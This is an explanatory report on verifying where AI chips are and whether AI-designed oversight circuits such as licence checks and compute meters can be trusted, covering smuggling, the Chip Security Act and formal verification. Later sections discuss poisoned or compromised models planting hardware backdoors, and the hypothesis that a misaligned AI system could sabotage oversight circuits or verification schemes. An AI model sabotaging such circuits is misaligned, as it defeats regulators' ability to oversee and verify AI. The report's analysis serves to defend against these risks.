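CSET recommends a central system of timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. One body would keep track of where every chip should be, even after several resales. That body could be the chip designers, a trusted third party, or the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Companies would choose their own methods at first, and BIS could make one compulsory after a testing period.

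The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would find for its cost. Timed signals found at least as many chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. This strongly supports the ranking under the assumptions CSET tried, but a simulation can't show how smugglers will react to a real system.

CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". The number of servers is one source of uncertainty. According to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critical commentary from a Washington think tank, CSET gives a range of 39 to 500. IAPS had estimated 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports. At that price, the annual cost would be:

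39 × $25,000 = about $1 million

500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million

In a 2024 study, IAPS was more optimistic and expected a simple software system to cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 demonstration ran on Google's ordinary cloud servers, so a regulator might not need to buy dedicated machines. Server costs don't include the firmware work, the register of chips or the staff to investigate alerts.

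Even the highest estimate of server costs is small compared with the value of the smuggling that location tracking is meant to disrupt. CSET and Tavenner cite an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At $30,000 each, those chips would be worth more than $13.5 billion.

That estimate is very uncertain, because researchers have to infer how much smuggling goes undetected. Feldgoise says it makes a big difference whether the hidden share is 50% or 90%. If investigators knew of 50,000 smuggled chips, for example, the total would be 100,000 at a hidden share of 50% and 500,000 at 90%. A regulator would have the same difficulty judging whether location checks had reduced smuggling.

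### The shortcomings

CSET supports location verification only with reservations. It expects the checks to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but says the shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention. Feldgoise adds that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra costs would deter.

A location check also can't stop a chip from working. If a chip never replies, officials know that something may be wrong, but not where the chip is. An offline licence would eventually disable such a chip, but a regulator would then face all the difficulties of licensing.

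Chips can also stop replying for innocent reasons. Suppose a regulator monitors 500,000 exported chips, 1,000 of them have been smuggled and gone silent, and 1% of the rest miss their checks in a given month because of network faults or repairs. The regulator would receive about 6,000 alerts, about five in six of them false. Many would come from the same few buildings, which would make them easier to sort out, but someone would still have to investigate. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes on-site inspections as effective but labour-intensive, and says there is not yet a system for accrediting outside auditors to share the work.

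Some chips may not be able to support location tracking securely. R Street Institute, citing CSET, notes that not every export-controlled chip has the protected area that holds attestation keys. CSET also compared signing the reply in ordinary software, firmware and new hardware. Ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure option. New hardware is the most secure, but it does nothing about chips already sold. CSET recommends firmware as a compromise, and R Street Institute calls it the least bad choice.

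R Street Institute's main objection is that the system could make AI chips less secure. It argues that a network path into the protected area would defeat that area's purpose, and that attackers could target the landmark servers. The concern about the servers is reasonable, since an outage could make thousands of chips appear to go missing at once.

The argument about the protected area is overstated, because an H100 can already sign a random number from a remote server as part of attestation without giving the server access to the data the chip is processing. New firmware could still introduce mistakes, so independent engineers should examine it before anyone installs it on hundreds of thousands of chips.

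IAPS warns that technically advanced opponents could manipulate the timing method, but thinks a central register of chips would make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state groups. The method is therefore better suited to catching commercial smugglers than to verifying a treaty with a major power.

### Experience in the field

Companies and governments already track some AI chips, though under easier conditions than an export regulator would face. Two people told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses similar tracking to locate its own AI chips across its data centres and guard against theft and other security breaches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Alphabet owns the chips, the servers and the network, so its experience suggests that tracking can work on a large scale when the owner wants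 it to, but a regulator would also have to deal with owners who don't want their chips tracked.

US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments that they thought smugglers might divert to China, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices don't depend on the chip and can help investigators follow a suspicious delivery, but they are less useful for checking every exported chip for years after installation.

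Nvidia requires some overseas cloud providers to use its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. A company can impose such a condition on customers it deals with directly, but many chips pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user. Feldgoise says each sale creates another opportunity for smuggling.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original version would require security mechanisms on high-performance AI chips before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

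The original bill gave the government 180 days to introduce the requirement. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 allows a year, and limits the requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the Act becomes law, according to the text Rehman quotes. This wording seems to favour techniques that existing chips can support over new security circuits. If the bill became law in December 2026, the rule might not apply until December 2027.

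Timed signals would be one of several options, including facility inspections and statements from companies. Rehman objects that the inspections would not have to be random or at short notice, which would give smugglers time to prepare.

In July 2026, supporters moved to add the Act and two other measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congressional leaders have since agreed to include the Act.

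The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposes the Act. In March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act and has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said the company never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview.

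Foster's account would be weak evidence by itself, because it is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill. But the H100 demonstration supports it, and Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports that independent experts said in 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips. It is therefore hard to argue that location tracking is infeasible on recent Nvidia chips, and fairer to call it untested, because a demonstration with willing participants is very different from a worldwide system that has to find smuggled chips.

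### Smuggling and remote access

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee about export controls. He said that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with the rules and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Transformer reports that Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but Nvidia and its critics now agree that smuggling occurs.

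In his opening statement, Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, also raised reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A location check can't detect remote use, because the chip is where it should be.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* similarly objects that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers, or it might be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible on a large scale. But a regulator looking for smuggled chips could manage with a rough position once a day or week. The objection about who uses the chip is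 much harder to answer.

The Commerce Department is dealing with remote use separately. On 16 November 2026 it issued a rule covering some foreign data centres that provide remote access to computing power. The law firm Wiley describes the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Officials enforcing such a rule need to know who the customers are, and cloud companies' records are a better source for that than a signal from the chip.

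### The accusation against the H20

Buyers also have to trust the chip. In late July 2025, the Chinese government summoned Nvidia over concerns that the H20, a less powerful AI chip designed for the Chinese market, could be tracked and remotely shut down. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reports that the meeting also covered American plans for location tracking, and that a US official had confirmed discussions about possible software or physical changes to chips.

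Nvidia denied the accusation, saying its chips have no "kill switches" or back doors and that both would be bad ideas. Transformer points out that neither timed location checks nor the Chip Security Act requires kill switches or back doors. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, says the location software would not reveal what models a chip was training or what data it was processing.

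American politics gave China some grounds for suspicion. In May 2025, Foster had told Reuters that he planned a bill that would also prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. His plan is not evidence, however, that the H20 contains a hidden circuit.

Chinese buyers can't easily settle the matter themselves, since outside researchers could not fully understand even the security system of the closely related H100. Nvidia knows far more about its own designs, but an AI-designed chip could weaken that advantage. If an AI system wrote a block that no engineer had fully read, Nvidia's assurance about it would depend on the company's tests, though this is again an inference.

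The suspicion could also hurt sales. Transformer reports the argument that compulsory tracking might push foreign customers towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, although Chinese chips were still far behind in 2025. Publishing the location software would let customers see what it does, but they would have to examine the chip itself to rule out a separate shutdown circuit.

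## Analyses of what can go wrong when AI designs the chip

Chips contained hidden flaws long before AI helped to design them. A typical AI chip combines the work of many engineers with ready-made blocks from other companies. It is designed with software that customers rarely get to inspect, and the fab may adjust its layout. Contracts can forbid a chip's designers to see how a bought-in block works, as Wheeler points out in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), and many designers don't know that the finished chip may be deliberately different from what they drew. A regulator therefore needs to know how AI increases or reduces this risk.

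Ordinary checks already miss many chip flaws. In *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation*, Chen, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) summarise a December 2024 meeting of chip-design and AI researchers. They report that critical bugs have escaped test suites with "100% coverage", and that defective computing chips pass factory tests at least ten times as often as the industry's targets allow.

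Security circuits have bugs too. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search six parts of three open-source root-of-trust projects. Petrie and Aarne suggest two of these projects, OpenTitan and Caliptra, as starting points for a guarantee processor. Maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security-relevant bugs. The count includes missing protections, and a bug didn't need a demonstrated attack to be counted. At least 37 of the bugs were in firmware that the maintainers can update, but a flaw in the RTL code stays in every chip made from it. OpenTitan and Caliptra began before language models were writing much hardware code, so most of these bugs are probably human mistakes.

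The same experiment shows how AI can reduce the risk. One agent summarises whom and what each part of the project should trust, others examine one file each, a sceptical reviewer rejects weak findings, and another agent tries to write tests that reproduce the rest. In a blind review, maintainers accepted between 83% and 100% of the findings on Caliptra's main firmware, depending on the model.

The agents also missed many bugs. The best model found 17 of 34 known bugs. With a weaker model, the reviewing agents rejected 8 of the 18 real bugs that the other agents had found. Across five scans with that model, 16 of 25 issues appeared in only one scan. A company should still run such a scan on a licence circuit, but a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that the circuit is sound.

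Analysts have raised five concerns about AI in particular: unintentional errors, optimisation that neglects security, compromised tools, organisations that want to weaken oversight of themselves, and AI systems that act against oversight on their own initiative. The last is still hypothetical for chip design.

### Honest errors

AI can misread a specification or write faulty RTL code, and make the same mistake in the tests. Chen and colleagues judged that frontier models' RTL code for complex designs was far too buggy to deliver the expected productivity gains. That judgement dates from a meeting two years ago, and AMD has since put AI-rewritten blocks into a design it sent for manufacture.

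Their argument about verification has held up better. AI can generate designs quickly, so checking them takes up a larger share of the work. Suppose that engineers need 30 days to write a block and 60 to verify it. If AI writes the block in one day, verification grows from two thirds of the schedule to 98%. A manager who wants to save more time would then have to cut verification.

AI can also help with verification, but researchers have trouble measuring how well. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) lists reliable ground truth, meaning test cases with known correct answers, among the unsolved problems. Its case study covers one module of NVDLA, an open-source AI accelerator. Configuration requests enter through that module, so engineers can look there for unauthorised requests before they affect the rest of the accelerator.

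Chip companies reply that AI-written work has to pass the same checks as any other. AMD's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Chip Design* says that AI must operate within strict validation and verification. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 40 AI systems for chip design, responds to the complaint that using a language model for such exact work is like "using dice to guide a scalpel". It says that the model only proposes changes, and conventional software accepts or rejects them. This safeguard works well for errors that software can recognise, such as a late signal or a broken factory rule, but poorly for a licence rule that the model has misunderstood, unless someone has written a check for that rule.

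*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how Hickey directed a small group of AI agents for five weeks, using consumer subscriptions. The agents wrote all the RTL code for a small processor, which he submitted for manufacture through a shared community service. He didn't review the proofs himself, because a small, trusted program checked each one.

The proofs covered only part of the chip. In the first version he submitted, 288 of the 902 flip-flops (cells that store one bit each) were in circuits that software had generated from machine-checked designs. Agents wrote the RTL code for the other 614. Equivalence checks then compared the netlist with the RTL code, but such checks can't catch a mistake already in the code.

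Hickey leaves it to people to decide what the chip should do and to read what the agents have proved. To make the results easier to read, the agents restate each one in simpler terms and prove that the simpler version follows from the full one. The simpler version can leave something out, but it can't claim more than was proved. A regulator could use such a statement for a licence circuit, for example "the chip never runs at full speed when its allowance is zero". Someone would still have to notice that this statement doesn't cover how the chip sets the allowance when power returns.

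Hickey specializes in formal methods and calls the design modest, so his project shows that this way of working is possible, but not that an ordinary chip team could copy it.

### Speed at the expense of security

A design program can also weaken security while doing exactly what its users asked, if they asked only for a faster or smaller chip. AlphaChip's proxy cost did not include timing, and a score based only on speed, power and area would likewise omit security.

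Many protections in a root of trust look unnecessary. Part of OpenTitan's boot code checks a value again right after finding a match. It also stores "true" and "false" as the numbers 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0. The two numbers differ in eight bits, so a fault that flips a single bit can't turn one into the other. MacDonald and colleagues warn that AI agents without the project's background mistake such protections for redundant code. They were writing about agents that review code, but an agent asked to shrink the code could make the same mistake and delete the protections.

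Equivalence checking might not reveal the deletion, because it compares how two circuits behave when they work normally, and a repeated check makes no difference until something goes wrong. Hickey's chip provides a harmless example of tools removing a circuit that has no effect. The agents had included a fourth arithmetic unit that was permanently switched off, and the synthesis software correctly removed its 64 flip-flops.

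That software was not AI, and engineers have long had to tell synthesis programs which apparently useless circuits to keep. AI extends the problem to the RTL code, which conventional optimisers don't rewrite as freely. No public evidence shows that an AI design tool has removed a security feature from a commercial chip. The remedy is for engineers to list each protection as a required function and check for it in the netlist, which would also preserve a compute meter.

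Commercial pressure could be harder to deal with. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that chip companies compromise on security testing because they rush to release products, and that buyers are poorly placed to judge how secure the chips are. If AI saves a company three months, the company can use that time for security tests or release the chip earlier.

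### Tools that nobody can inspect

An engineer can read every line of a design, find nothing wrong and still get a bad chip if the design software is compromised. The classic version of this argument concerns compilers, which translate source text into code a computer can run. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a lecture by a co-creator of the Unix operating system, describes a compiler that secretly adds an extra password to the Unix login program. The compiler also recognises its own source text and inserts the hidden changes into any new compiler built from it. The attacker can then remove every trace from the source text of both programs, and the extra password will still work.

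Thompson concluded that checking source code can't protect people who use untrusted code. He used a compiler as his example, but said he could have chosen any program that handles other programs, or even hardware microcode. He also said that tampering becomes harder to detect at lower levels.

Synthesis software is the closest equivalent in chip design, because it translates readable RTL code into a netlist that is too large to read. Clean RTL code for a licence circuit therefore doesn't prove that the netlist is clean. RTL code written by a language model is easier to check, because engineers can read it, at least for a small circuit. Checking gets harder when an AI agent also runs the later steps. Siemens (2026) describes an agent, launched in March, that coordinates RTL generation, verification, layout and final physical checks. Such an agent could affect both a circuit and the checks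 on it if it were compromised.

Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri (2026) review the field in *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* and conclude that language models bring severe vulnerabilities as well as great opportunities. A compromised model or poisoned training data could put a hardware backdoor into a design. No such case in a commercial AI chip appears to be public.

### Wheeler's reply to Thompson

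Wheeler showed that Thompson's attack is detectable if a second, independent compiler is available. His method, diverse double-compiling, works as follows when the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself:

1. The tester obtains the suspect compiler's source text and a second compiler from another supplier.
2. The tester uses the second compiler to compile that source text. The result is a new compiler.
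3. The tester uses the new compiler to compile the same source text again.
4. The tester compares the final result, bit for bit, with the suspect compiler.

The program from step 2 will usually look different from the suspect compiler, because another supplier's compiler produced it. But if both are faithful to the source text, they do the same job and should produce identical results when they compile that text. A hidden change in the suspect compiler would show up as a difference in step 4.

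Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that had been deliberately corrupted. The second compiler may have faults, as long as it compiles this source text correctly and doesn't contain the same hidden change. The defender has an advantage because they can choose the second compiler late and in secret, while an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler the defender might choose. A successful test shows only that the program matches its source text, so someone still has to read that text.

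Wheeler thought that his method could in theory extend to chips, but saw three obstacles:

- The tester needs a second, trusted way of producing the chip or simulating it.
- The tester needs a way to decide whether two chips are equal, although real chips all have small defects.
- The tester needs layout details that companies often keep secret, sometimes from their own designers.

A result for one chip also doesn't cover the next one, even if the fab made both at the same time.

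The method works even less well for AI models. A tester could not rebuild a language model from a short source text. The developer would have to repeat the training, at great expense, and would probably not get an identical model. Two models will also write different RTL code from the same specification even when neither sabotages the design, so comparing their code bit for bit would be useless.

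Comparing independent tools is still a good idea. A chip company can synthesize a netlist with one supplier's software and check it with another supplier's equivalence software. For a small licence circuit, it could also have two teams write separate versions, then use formal verification to search for any input on which the versions' outputs differ. In Hickey's project, three different agents built the three checkers that covered the path from specification to netlist. The checkers' results conflicted twice, which a single checker could not have revealed, and a byte-level comparison settled the differences.

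Tools with different names may not be independent, because two AI agents may run on the same model, and two models may have learned the same mistake from the same public code.

### Agents that explain themselves

Zang and colleagues describe AI agents as "probabilistic and opaque", unlike older design algorithms, whose behaviour engineers can repeat and analyse mathematically. An agent may mistakenly connect a clock signal to a reset pin, or lose track of an overall requirement during a months-long project. A licence rule is such a requirement because it must hold in every part of the chip and every later revision.

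The survey's main remedy is traceability, meaning that each agent should leave a record linking the engineer's goal to the change it made, for example from "this signal arrives too late" to "insert a buffer on this wire". The survey also recommends that agents supply formal properties with their code, so that engineers can trust a proof instead of the model.

For a regulator, a proof is better evidence than the record, because anyone with a sound checking program can verify the proof without trusting whoever wrote it. The record is more text from the same model. It can help an engineer find an accidental error, but a faulty or compromised model could produce a convincing explanation for a bad circuit.

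Even so, someone has to choose what to prove. According to a summary of *Redwood* (2026), one AI system produced both Redwood's design and its formal proofs. A system that misinterpreted the specification could produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. Zang and colleagues also describe an agent that writes the code for checking a layout against the factory's rules, and they list flawed rule files among the risks. An inspector would therefore have to find out where the checks came from as well as whether the design passed them.

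### Organisations that want to weaken oversight

The people who commission a chip may not want its oversight circuit to work. O'Gara and colleagues note that the potential power of large AI models could give some actors a strong incentive to evade hardware mechanisms. They want the mechanisms to withstand attackers as capable as states. One of Petrie and Aarne's design goals is a guarantee processor with no intentional flaws that would let insiders bypass it.

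Companies that both design AI chips and train models, such as OpenAI with Jalapeño and Google with its TPUs, have a conflict of interest. If a law capped training and relied on meters in these chips, each company would be responsible for the meter that measured its own compliance. There is no evidence that either has weakened an oversight circuit, and neither has announced a chip with a compute meter for regulators.

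The evidence about governments is older and also incomplete. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately put subtle weaknesses into two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They use these examples to show why a state might distrust even a published design, since weaknesses can be hard to spot in a finished design.

AI could make sabotage easier to keep secret. In a conventional project, designers and verification engineers might both notice that a meter undercounts, and any of them could tell an inspector. A company that designed a meter the way Architect Labs designed Redwood would have far fewer potential whistleblowers. But AI agents can automatically record every instruction and change. Hickey's agents kept a log that they could add to but not rewrite, and it listed more than 250 numbered errors from the mathematical part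 of the project. Inspectors could learn a lot from such a log if the company had to preserve it from the start.

### Joint design by parties who distrust each other

Aarne and Petrie propose that states design the guarantee processor and its enclosure in a way that doesn't require them to trust one another. They describe three approaches, which states could combine:

- An international group reviews an existing design, and its designers have to justify each choice.
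- Engineers from several states develop a new design together and justify each choice as they go.
- Rival blocs each design and make a security processor to the same specification. All data passes through both processors, and the device locks if their outputs differ.

The third approach works best with two blocs. A backdoor in one processor is little use if the other processor stops it, so countries outside the blocs can trust the device too, provided they don't think the blocs are colluding. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the duplication might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, which they don't think rules out the approach. The circuit that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure that both blocs trust. One solution is to put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

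Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, because neither wants the other to be able to break in. Aarne and Petrie would not extend this to the guarantee processor. If one bloc designed the other's licence circuit, it could hide a flaw there and use it to restrict the other's chips.

Aarne and Petrie expect a processor's logic to be easier to verify after the fact than an enclosure, because engineers have better formal methods for circuits than for physical defences. This is encouraging for AI-designed circuits, but AI complicates the proposal in two ways they don't discuss.

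One is that both blocs might use the same AI model. Suppose that each processor has a 10% chance of containing a particular serious flaw. If the chances are independent, both processors will contain it only 1% of the time:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

If the same model wrote both versions and misread the same sentence of the specification each time, the figure could be close to 10%. The blocs would get more protection by using different models or by having people write one of the versions.

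AI also makes design choices harder to justify. An engineer can explain why a circuit repeats a check, but when an AI program such as Nvidia's PrefixRL has searched through thousands of circuits, the only reason available for its choice may be a better score. A suspicious government could reasonably refuse to accept such a circuit without a formal proof of what it does. For a small oversight processor that doesn't have to be fast, it would be simpler to leave out unusual optimisations.

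### AI systems that act against oversight

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, raise the possibility that a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might sabotage oversight for its own ends. If states used such a system to secure a verification scheme, it might undermine the scheme.

Applying this to chip design is an inference, because Scher and Thiergart discuss AI that helps run a verification scheme, not AI that designs the scheme's circuits. The concern is also hypothetical, since there is no public report of an AI system deliberately weakening an oversight circuit. It would matter most where AI writes both the RTL code and the tests.

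Hardware takes so long to replace that a circuit designed to resist today's largest attacks could still be in use when much larger ones become possible. Scher and Thiergart point out that the largest attacks today might involve the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. A state with AI systems as good as human experts might be able to assign 100,000 of them to an attack.

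They reply that defenders can use capable AI too, and that inspectors with physical access to data centres can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. But they think it is probably futile to design mechanisms now that would withstand superintelligent AI.

In less extreme cases, many of the defences against honest errors would also help. A formal proof that a meter counts every operation is valid even if the system that designed the meter was careless, compromised or hostile. AI review is less reassuring if the same model designs and reviews the chip, so a regulator would want a model from another developer to review it and human engineers to read the most important parts.

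### Checks at each design step

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which an AI system designed an oversight circuit, such as a compute meter or a licence check, and independent engineers then looked for faults in it. MacDonald and colleagues come close because they studied roots of trust, but their agents reviewed existing code. Hickey's agents designed a chip, but not an oversight device. The missing experiment need not be expensive, since Petrie's licence block has at most 40,000 transistors and researchers could test the logic of such a block on an FPGA without paying a fab.

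Until someone does this, a regulator has to reason from the checks available at each step. These checks are strongest between the RTL code and the layout, where software can compare each description of the circuit with the next. The specification can't be checked this way because there is no earlier formal description to compare it with.

| Design step | Reported use of AI | Independent check | What the check could miss |
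|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Language models divide it into modules and tighten the wording | The regulator's engineers compare it with the legal rule | A situation that nobody thought of |
| RTL code | AI rewrote blocks for AMD and wrote all the code for Hickey's chip | Formal verification of properties chosen by people, or comparison with a separately written version | A missing property, or a mistake in both versions |
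| Tests and proofs | One AI system wrote both for *Redwood* | People review the statements and test situations, and another program rechecks the proofs | The same misreading in the code and the tests |
| Synthesis | AI chooses settings for conventional software | Equivalence checking with another supplier's program | Lost protections that have no effect in normal operation |
| Layout | AlphaChip places macros, and Siemens offers an agent for later steps too | Separate software checks timing, factory rules and agreement with the netlist | Errors already in the netlist, or flawed rule files |
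| Manufacture | AI helps to predict printing faults, according to Chen and colleagues | An outside laboratory tests and examines finished chips | Differences in chips outside the sample |
| Firmware | AI wrote it for Redwood, and MacDonald and colleagues used AI to look for bugs | Outside engineers review the source text and rebuild the program from it | Flaws in a later update |

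## Tests of whether a finished design or chip can be checked

A regulator would not need to know who or what designed an oversight circuit if its own engineers could check the finished product. Software already does most of the comparison between the RTL code and the layout. Comparing the code with a specification in ordinary language is harder. Checking the manufactured chip against its layout is also harder, because someone has to take the chip apart.

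### Why testing is not enough

The obvious way to check a circuit is to feed it inputs and look at the outputs. Suppose that part of a licence circuit has 64 input bits. One bit shows whether the licence is valid, and the other 63 hold the remaining allowance. The chip may run at full speed only if the licence is valid and the allowance is above zero. There are 2^64 possible inputs, so a machine that tries a billion a second would need:

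2^64 / 10^9 = 1.84 × 10^10 seconds, or about 585 years

Most circuits also store values, and the same input can have different effects depending on those values. With another 64 bits of stored values, there would be 2^128 combinations, which would take about 10^22 years to test.

Engineers therefore test a sample of the inputs, which works well for mistakes that many inputs trigger. If one input in a million triggers a mistake, a billion random tests will almost certainly reveal it. But if only one of the 2^64 inputs does, the same billion tests have about a one in 18 billion chance of finding it. Honest mistakes are occasionally that rare, and anyone who put in a hardware backdoor would want its trigger to be that rare. LUBIS EDA, a company that sells formal verification, says simulation frequently misses bugs that appear only with a particular sequence of instructions and stored values.

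### How a proof covers every input

Formal verification reasons about the circuit's logic instead of trying inputs one at a time. In the licence example, three cases cover everything:

- If the licence is invalid, the chip must run slowly, whatever the allowance. This covers 2^63 inputs.
- If the licence is valid and the allowance is zero, the chip must also run slowly. This covers one input.
- If the licence is valid and the allowance is above zero, the chip may run at full speed. This covers the remaining 2^63 − 1 inputs.

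Software can show from the gates that the circuit gives the correct output in every case, and for a circuit this simple, this takes a fraction of a second.

Equivalence checking uses the same kind of reasoning to compare two circuits. Suppose the RTL code allows full speed when "the licence is valid and the allowance is above zero", and the synthesis program builds gates for "it is not the case that the licence is invalid or the allowance is zero". These are two ways of writing the same rule. The checking program connects both versions to the same inputs and searches for an input that makes their outputs differ. If it finds one, engineers can see what went wrong. If it proves that no such input exists, the netlist matches the code.

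A licence rule also has to hold at every clock tick, and engineers usually prove this by induction. They prove that the rule holds when the chip powers on, and that if it holds at one tick, it holds at the next, whatever inputs arrive.

The second part can fail even when the circuit is correct, because the software also checks combinations of stored values that the circuit can never reach. Engineers then have to prove extra facts, called invariants, that rule out these combinations. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) found almost all of their invariants manually by studying failed proofs.

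Many companies accept a bounded proof, which covers every input but only a limited number of clock ticks. On a chip with a one-gigahertz clock, 1,000 ticks last a millionth of a second, while a one-week licence lasts about 6 × 10^14 ticks. A bounded proof that started with a fresh licence would stop long before the licence ran out, so a regulator should ask whether a proof is bounded and where it starts.

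### The proof of Ibex

Ibex, a small open-source processor, is the main processor core in the OpenTitan root of trust. lowRISC's *Open source correctness proof for Ibex* describes a proof that Ibex's RTL code matches the official specification of RISC-V, an open standard for the commands a processor executes. Given the same inputs, the code and the specification will always produce the same memory operations in the same order.

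The proof consists of about 900 properties. Free software can now check all of them in under 45 minutes on a good computer. A foreign government that wanted to use Ibex could download the RTL code, the specification and the tools, and repeat the proof itself. Gu and colleagues had no comparable materials for the H100 and had to work out its security system from intercepted messages.

lowRISC lists some exceptions, mainly how the processor fetches instructions, behaviour that the standard leaves open, and settings other than the ones in the proof. The proof also covers the order of the memory operations but not how long they take, and the time a circuit takes can sometimes reveal information about a secret key. RISC-V has no rule about licences either, so a chip could execute every instruction correctly and still apply the wrong limit.

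The work that led to this proof found bugs that other methods had missed. Ploix and colleagues mainly studied CHERIoT-Ibex, Microsoft's version of the processor, which has extra hardware to stop programs from using memory without permission. They found around 30 bugs, mostly in the new features. Four of the bugs broke the design's central security rule, that a program can never increase its own access rights.

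They also found one bug in the ordinary Ibex, in the circuit that checks whether the processor may fetch an instruction from a given part of memory. Ibex had already been through extensive conventional testing, according to Design & Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex*. The announcement advises engineers not to rely on any single technique, and Ploix and colleagues warn against claiming that a proof makes a processor absolutely correct.

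### Why a small circuit is easier to prove correct

Ploix and colleagues considered an unbounded proof a reasonable goal because Ibex is small and simple. By default it has three pipeline stages, no cache and no branch predictor (a circuit that guesses which instructions will come next). An H100 has two million times as many transistors as the largest licence block Petrie allows for. Nobody has published a proof of this kind for a whole AI chip.

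The location of the oversight circuit also affects how easily it can be checked. Petrie and Aarne write that spreading the circuit throughout an AI chip may make it harder to disable but would make outside audits difficult. They suggest keeping it in separate blocks whose designs the company could publish. The company could then keep the rest of the chip secret, although inspectors would still have to check how the published blocks connect to it.

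A licence circuit would be easier to prove correct than Ibex because it would be smaller, but harder because someone would have to write a machine-readable specification of the licence rule. Ibex uses the RISC-V instruction set, which already has an official specification of this kind that many engineers have used and corrected.

Writing security properties may be the weakest point in formal verification. *Security Properties for Open-Source Hardware Designs* (2024) reports that researchers have plenty of open-source designs and verification tools, but that security properties are "scarce, hard to find, and hard to write". When the researchers wrote properties for known bugs, a leading commercial tool found those bugs. This is good evidence that the tools work when an engineer knows what to look for.

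The evidence on unknown bugs is less encouraging. *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018) identified a class of security bugs in RTL code that leading verification tools were especially bad at detecting. The tools may have improved in the eight years since, but no tool can check a property that nobody has written down, and engineers won't write one for a danger they haven't thought of.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra beyond the processor

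The proof of Ibex covers only the processor, so it could not have revealed problems in the many other parts of OpenTitan. IEEE Computer Society's *OpenTitan Security Verification* describes a formal check of one of these parts, the circuit that controls the one-time-programmable memory, which chips use for data such as secret keys. The researchers tracked where information could flow inside the circuit and found a potential leak. They reported it to the OpenTitan team with a proposed solution, and the team issued a patch.

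*An Investigation of Hardware Security Bug Characteristics in Open-Source Projects* (2024) found that 52.9% of the OpenTitan bugs in its study period were security bugs. The share is high partly because OpenTitan is a security chip. Its cryptographic circuits had the most security bugs. Most repairs changed a single file and at most 30 lines, so a reviewer can't assume that a dangerous mistake will be large.

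Because OpenTitan is open source, it is easier to find out what its engineers checked. lowRISC's *Verification Stages* links each security feature in Ibex to a test that exercises it. A regulator could ask for a similar list for a compute meter and see at once if a feature had no test.

Caliptra would fit more directly into an AI chip. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* presents it as a root of trust for data-centre chips, including GPUs and TPUs. The Alliance's *Caliptra Documentation* includes proofs for the elliptic-curve cryptography circuit and testing guides for several other cryptographic circuits.

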